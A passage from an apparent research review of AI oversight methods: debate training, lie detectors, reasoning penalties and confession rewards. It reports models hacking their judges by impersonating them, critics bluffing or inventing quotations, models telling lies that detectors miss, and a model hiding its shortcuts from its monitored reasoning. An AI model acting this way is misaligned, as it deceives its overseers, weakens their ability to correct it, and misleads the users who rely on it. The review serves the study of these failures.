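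The judge voted on each solution eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, so six votes earned her 0.75. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

Alice's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She had learned to impersonate the judge or another participant in comments she added to her solutions. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained such comments. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

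Kenton and colleagues tried two simple fixes, and both made things worse. Alice learned to hack the judge faster when it compared two solutions and chose the better one. When she had to write short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

### Adding a critic

In the debate version, a critic called Bob wrote an objection to Alice's solution before the judge voted. The same model played Alice and Bob, and Bob's reward was one minus Alice's. The researchers also trained Alice directly on the correct answers to get an upper bound for comparison.

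| What decided Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the ceiling. That figure is rough, because the gain is only two percentage points and the ceiling comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues care more that, with a critic, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its highest level after the peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as accurate as before. This stability matters because a developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so can't stop training at the right moment.

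Slower training could explain some of this. For the debates, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used half of each training batch for Bob. But Alice's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, which left plenty of time for hacking to appear.

The result also depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the designers restrict the players. Some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit also prevents Bob from explaining those errors fully.

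Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. One version of Bob was told to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and he ended up as quarrelsome as a version told to attack.

Rewards could also override instructions to lie. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, and once let slip "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then raised her accuracy to about its usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This is encouraging, but the test was mild, because a model might not give up a goal of its own as readily as it drops an instruction.

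Another experiment is less encouraging for debate, which depends on honest critics being able to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train two critics. One learned to say whether a solution was right, and did so reasonably well. The other was trained to persuade the judge to reach the right verdict, but improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway, or that its votes were too noisy for the critic to learn from.

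Another experiment weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate, and her own accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Rebuttals had added little in the experiments with untrained models, but they may become more useful once a critic has learned to bluff.

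### Critics who win by exaggerating

The judge did worse in a similar experiment. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, also trained one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions. Their critics learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and denounce it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. With the weaker of two judges, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

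| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard, with more than a third unsolved at the start | Easier, and mostly within the model's ability |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words |
| Judge's accuracy | Held up | Fell |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose | Rose |

Wells and colleagues blame two features of their rules, which were that the critic gained only by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and that it spoke last. But both features were also present in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the judge still performed well, so they can't be the whole explanation. The word limit and the stronger judge are more likely reasons for the difference. Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems instead. They think Wells and colleagues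 had to restrict their model's reasoning because it could already solve most of the problems. No one has varied these features one at a time.

The solver kept improving while the judge got worse because the training method compares eight attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still score higher on average, so the solver still learns to produce them, though more slowly because the differences in score are noisier. A developer who only cares about the solutions might tolerate a dishonest critic. However, the published curves come from a single random seed, and the judge would stop being useful if it accepted correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

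A critic that never learns can't develop tricks for convincing the judge. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) improved solutions by generating many and keeping the one that scored best. Improving only the solver, against a fixed critic, worked about as well as improving both. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, however, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. Picking the best of several answers puts less pressure on a judge than long training does, because it can only find tricks that the original model already uses occasionally. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough when picking the best answer but fail under long training.

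Matching the rewards to the theory doesn't guarantee success either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, in which the liar has to locate the error. They carefully designed the rewards to fit the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives.

### Can rhetoric sway human judges?

People also make errors that a debater can exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models argue about who was guilty in four short detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: early framing meant to influence how readers judged what followed (anchoring), logical fallacies, jargon, or greater length. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The study analysed the verdicts of 369 people, who each read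 one debate.

The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. That shift is from a neutral position, so moving the devices from one side to the other changes the vote by about 17 points. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any single device.

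These debates were probably more manipulative than average, because Liu and colleagues first tested each one on six language models and kept it only if it swayed at least one model and pushed none the other way. But the debaters were only following instructions, and a model trained on thousands of human verdicts could discover more effective manipulative techniques, including ones nobody has named. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work by Jiaxin Wen's group in which training on human feedback encouraged convincing but factually flawed answers.

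Only 30% of readers correctly identified the side using a device, and they voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among everyone else. Readers who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Directing judges to the evidence might help, but people who mention evidence may simply be more careful readers.

Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had the same speaking order throughout, so the gap could be due to an advantage in speaking first or to two of the mysteries being harder than the other two.

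### Steering the debate towards a blind spot

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debate is vulnerable when the judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards questions the judge gets wrong. A judge who is almost always right can therefore still reach the wrong verdict in every debate.

The dispute over 1,024 invoices shows how this could work. Suppose the judge misreads the handwriting on invoice 610, so that $100 looks like $800, and reads every other invoice correctly. Alice claims a total that is $700 too high. Each time she splits the invoices in two, she puts the extra $700 in the half that contains invoice 610. Bob is honest, so he challenges that half every time. After ten halvings they reach invoice 610, and the judge reads $800 and rules for Alice. She wins every time this way, even though the judge misreads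 fewer than one in a thousand invoices.

A model might find such a blind spot through training without anyone intending it to. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines the argument a developer would have to make before relying on debate training. According to the sketch, random errors in the judge's verdicts should average out during training, but systematic errors would remain. The developer would therefore have to show that human judgments contain few systematic errors and that the AI judge imitating those people adds few of its own, though the sketch does not specify how many would be acceptable.

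In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving instead proposes designing the procedure so that its result stays safe even if human judges are systematically wrong about some questions. The procedure would resemble the robust computations that Chen and colleagues rely on.

Voudouris suggests juries as a partial remedy, which works if the jurors make different mistakes. But if a shared bias makes each of 11 jurors right only 40% of the time on some question, the majority is right about 25% of the time. A debater who exploits that bias therefore has a better chance against the jury than against a single juror.

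### Training with a lie detector

A developer could give the judge a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. But such detectors often miss unfamiliar kinds of lies, and training might favour those lies.

Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested this in 2025 with a method called SOLiD. They built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples in which an assistant knows a sensitive fact and can either reveal it or mislead the user. A detector examines each answer. If it flags the answer as a lie, a careful evaluator scores it. Otherwise, a cheaper evaluator that accepts plausible lies scores it. Cundy and Gleave found that training produced an honest model only if the detector caught a large share of lies and the training did not move the model too far from its starting point.

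*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simulated evaluators. When an honest answer competes with a lie, the lie wins about 73% of the time if the detector missed it and 12% if the detector caught it.

| Share of lies the detector catches | How often an average lie wins | How often a missed lie wins |
|---|---|---|
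| 60% | 36% | 73% |
| 90% | 18% | 73% |
| 99% | 13% | 73% |

Lying loses on average in every row. But a model that learned to tell only the lies the detector misses would win 73% of the time, regardless of the detector's average performance. A better detector makes this harder to learn because the training data contain fewer successful lies.

In one example, an assistant knows that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. She asks how the preparations are going. A model trained with a detector that caught 80% of lies told her she was doing well and warned her about police patrols, but didn't mention the leak. The detector's suspicion score was 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1.

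With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a model with one billion parameters to 14%, still one in seven, for one with 405 billion. A sceptic would have predicted a rise. The fall is partly because larger models were less deceptive before the reinforcement learning began.

The detector also needs training examples that resemble the task. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on a different collection of lies, it flagged more than 30% of the truthful answers from one family of models when set to catch 90% of lies. Rejecting every flagged answer worked about as well as sending flagged answers to the careful evaluator, so a developer can avoid the expense of the evaluator, but still needs labelled lies to train the detector.

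SOLiD uses the detector only to label examples before reinforcement learning starts. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite other research in which models learned to evade detectors that penalised them directly during training. In at least one case, a strong enough limit on how far the model could change prevented this.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer may be tempted to penalise any dishonest plan that appears there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning.

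Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. The penalty probably caused the change, because in a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

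An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, highlights the passage and adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning. A model with that ability would be more likely to respond to such a penalty by leaving suspicious words out of its reasoning than by becoming more honest.

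### Rewarding confessions separately

If admitting shortcuts lowers a model's score, training teaches it to stop admitting them. One way to avoid this is to ask for a confession after the answer and score the two separately. Suppose a model takes a shortcut and earns a full point for its answer. A second judge then reads its confession and awards another point if the confession is accurate. The model keeps the first point whatever it confesses, so it loses nothing by telling the truth.

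In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to confess to faults in its answers. When the model had lied or hidden a shortcoming, it often admitted this in its confession, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest.

A model can hack the second judge too. The method works if telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the second point. That seems plausible for a blatant shortcut, such as deleting a failing test, which the judge can confirm from the records. It is less plausible for a subtle error that the judge can't find, because the judge may then reward a false "I found no problems" as much as an honest one. Confessions also don't stop the model from taking shortcuts, since shortcuts still earn the first point, but they can help the interrogator decide which answers to distrust.

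### How could a developer show that a judge is safe to train against?

The developer would have to test the judge on answers from the model in training, because the model may not learn to fool the judge until training starts. Kenton and colleagues did this by comparing the judge's verdicts with correct answers that never affected the reward. If the reward rises while accuracy measured against those correct answers stays flat or falls, the model is probably fooling the judge.

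Such a test needs many wrong answers. If the judge rejects 299 out of 299 randomly chosen wrong answers, the developer can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of wrong answers like these. Further training can produce different wrong answers, so the developer would have to repeat the test as the model changes.

A harder test would be to train a separate model only to make the judge accept wrong answers, for at least as long as the planned training. If that model finds no reliable trick, this is better evidence that the judge is hard to fool than an ordinary run in which no trick happened to appear. The judge should also face a critic trained to make it reject correct answers, since that is how Wells and colleagues' judge failed.

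The remaining problem is how to get from questions with known answers to questions without them. A finding by Kenton and colleagues offers some hope. When they trained on a fifth of the data, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors vary less from question to question than the mathematics does. If so, a trick that a model learned on questions without known answers might also show up on questions with known answers mixed in among them, as long as the model couldn't tell which were which. But a trick that works only on legal arguments would never show up in a test of mathematics problems.
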